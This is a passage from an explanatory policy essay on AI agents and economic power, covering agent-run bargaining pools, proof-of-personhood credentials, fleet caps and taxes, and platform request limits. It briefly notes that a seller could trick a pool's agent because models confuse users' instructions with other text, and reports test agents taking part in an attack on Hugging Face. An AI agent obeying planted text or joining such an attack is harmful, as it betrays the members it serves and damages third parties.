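But the other side could try to win over whoever runs the pool. In the example of the exclusive contracts, the seller stood to gain 21, so it could secretly pay the manager 5 to sign for everyone and still keep 16, while the members would lose 27. If an AI agent runs the pool, the seller could bribe the company that provides the agent instead. The seller might also trick the agent, since language models sometimes fail to distinguish their users' instructions from other text, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

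The manager also knows what each member would settle for. A developer who got hold of the three neighbours' private figures could approach them separately and pay $8,000 in total instead of $15,000. The manager might also sacrifice a few members for the rest, for example by accepting a large rent increase on the ground floor in return for a freeze on the floors above.

Members can protect themselves by voting on the final deal and by hiring someone independent to check the record of offers. Deciding when they should be free to leave is harder. If they can leave at any time, a bad manager will soon lose them, but the other side can also lure them away one by one. Letting them leave only between negotiations would be a reasonable compromise. Competition law may forbid some pools, and landlords can form their own where the law allows it.

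### One person, one voice

Proof-of-personhood credentials would stop a well-equipped minority from flooding a public consultation, because each person could submit only one comment. An issuer would check, perhaps with a passport or an eye scan, that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and then give them a digital token to submit with their comment. The agency running the consultation wouldn't need to know their name. These credentials would break the part of the fourth link that depends on volume. Pattison and colleagues similarly suggest that agents could show that somebody has authorised them without revealing who.

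Wladawsky-Berger (2026) expects sites with ordinary logins to remain vulnerable to people who multiply their activity through agents. He adds that proof of personhood would need widespread adoption. If only half the population had a credential, a consultation that required one would exclude the other half. Countries with a national digital identity are closer to widespread adoption, and Malta already requires a digital identity for its free AI course.

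The simplest way around the limit is to pay real people to lend their tokens. Paying 10,000 people $5 each would cost a campaign $50,000, which an industry facing an expensive new rule could easily afford. Credentials also wouldn't stop a company from contacting half a million people and writing comments for those who really agree.

The credentials have other drawbacks. People may be afraid to criticise a government that could trace a token back to them, and someone without identity papers might not be able to get one. Officials also consider the arguments in consultation responses, not just the number of responses, so a rich company limited to one submission could still use its agents to make it the most persuasive.

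### Caps and taxes on large fleets

A government could cap the number of agents that one principal may run, or tax those above a certain number. Under either measure, extra money would buy less extra capability. How much this would help depends on what the agents are doing.

A tax would make little difference to a search for the lowest price, because a large fleet already faces sharply diminishing returns. In the earlier example, a firm buying a hundred machines paid over $17 less for each than someone buying one. If a tax doubled the firm's cost to a dollar per quote, the firm would stop at 140 quotes instead of 199, and its advantage would shrink by less than a dollar per machine.

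A tax would have a larger effect in a contest. If one side's agents do three times as much work per dollar, a tax that doubled that side's costs would cut its chance of winning from 75% to 60%. Making the other side's agents twice as good would have the same effect.

Sharp and colleagues warn that caps could hold back innovation, and that forcing companies to share computing power could take it away from large projects that benefit society. A simple cap would restrict a drug company running 10,000 agents to look for a new antibiotic as much as a ticket tout running 10,000 to buy up concert seats. If the government exempted research, it would need inspectors to check who was really doing it, because the tout would have a reason to claim the exemption too.

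Counting agents is harder than counting employees. One fast agent can do the work of ten slow ones, and an owner can divide agents among twenty companies or run them from abroad. A tax on computing power would avoid having to decide what counts as one agent, but it would also make useful work more expensive.

Governments may find it easier to justify limits on grounds of security than of equality. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Warner cited the attack when he introduced his bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

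Online platforms are well placed to enforce limits because they can see requests as they arrive. Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, a large platform could set a reasonable threshold for requests from an agent, then restrict the agent or charge its provider for exceeding it. The Office of Senator Mark Warner gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The provision is meant to protect platforms from the cost of heavy traffic, and a rich user could cover the fee charged to the provider.

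A limit of this kind could hurt poorer people more than rich ones. A pooled agent that looks for flats for a thousand tenants would send far more requests than an agent working for one wealthy buyer, and so reach the threshold first. To prevent this, the threshold would have to rise with the number of people an agent serves.
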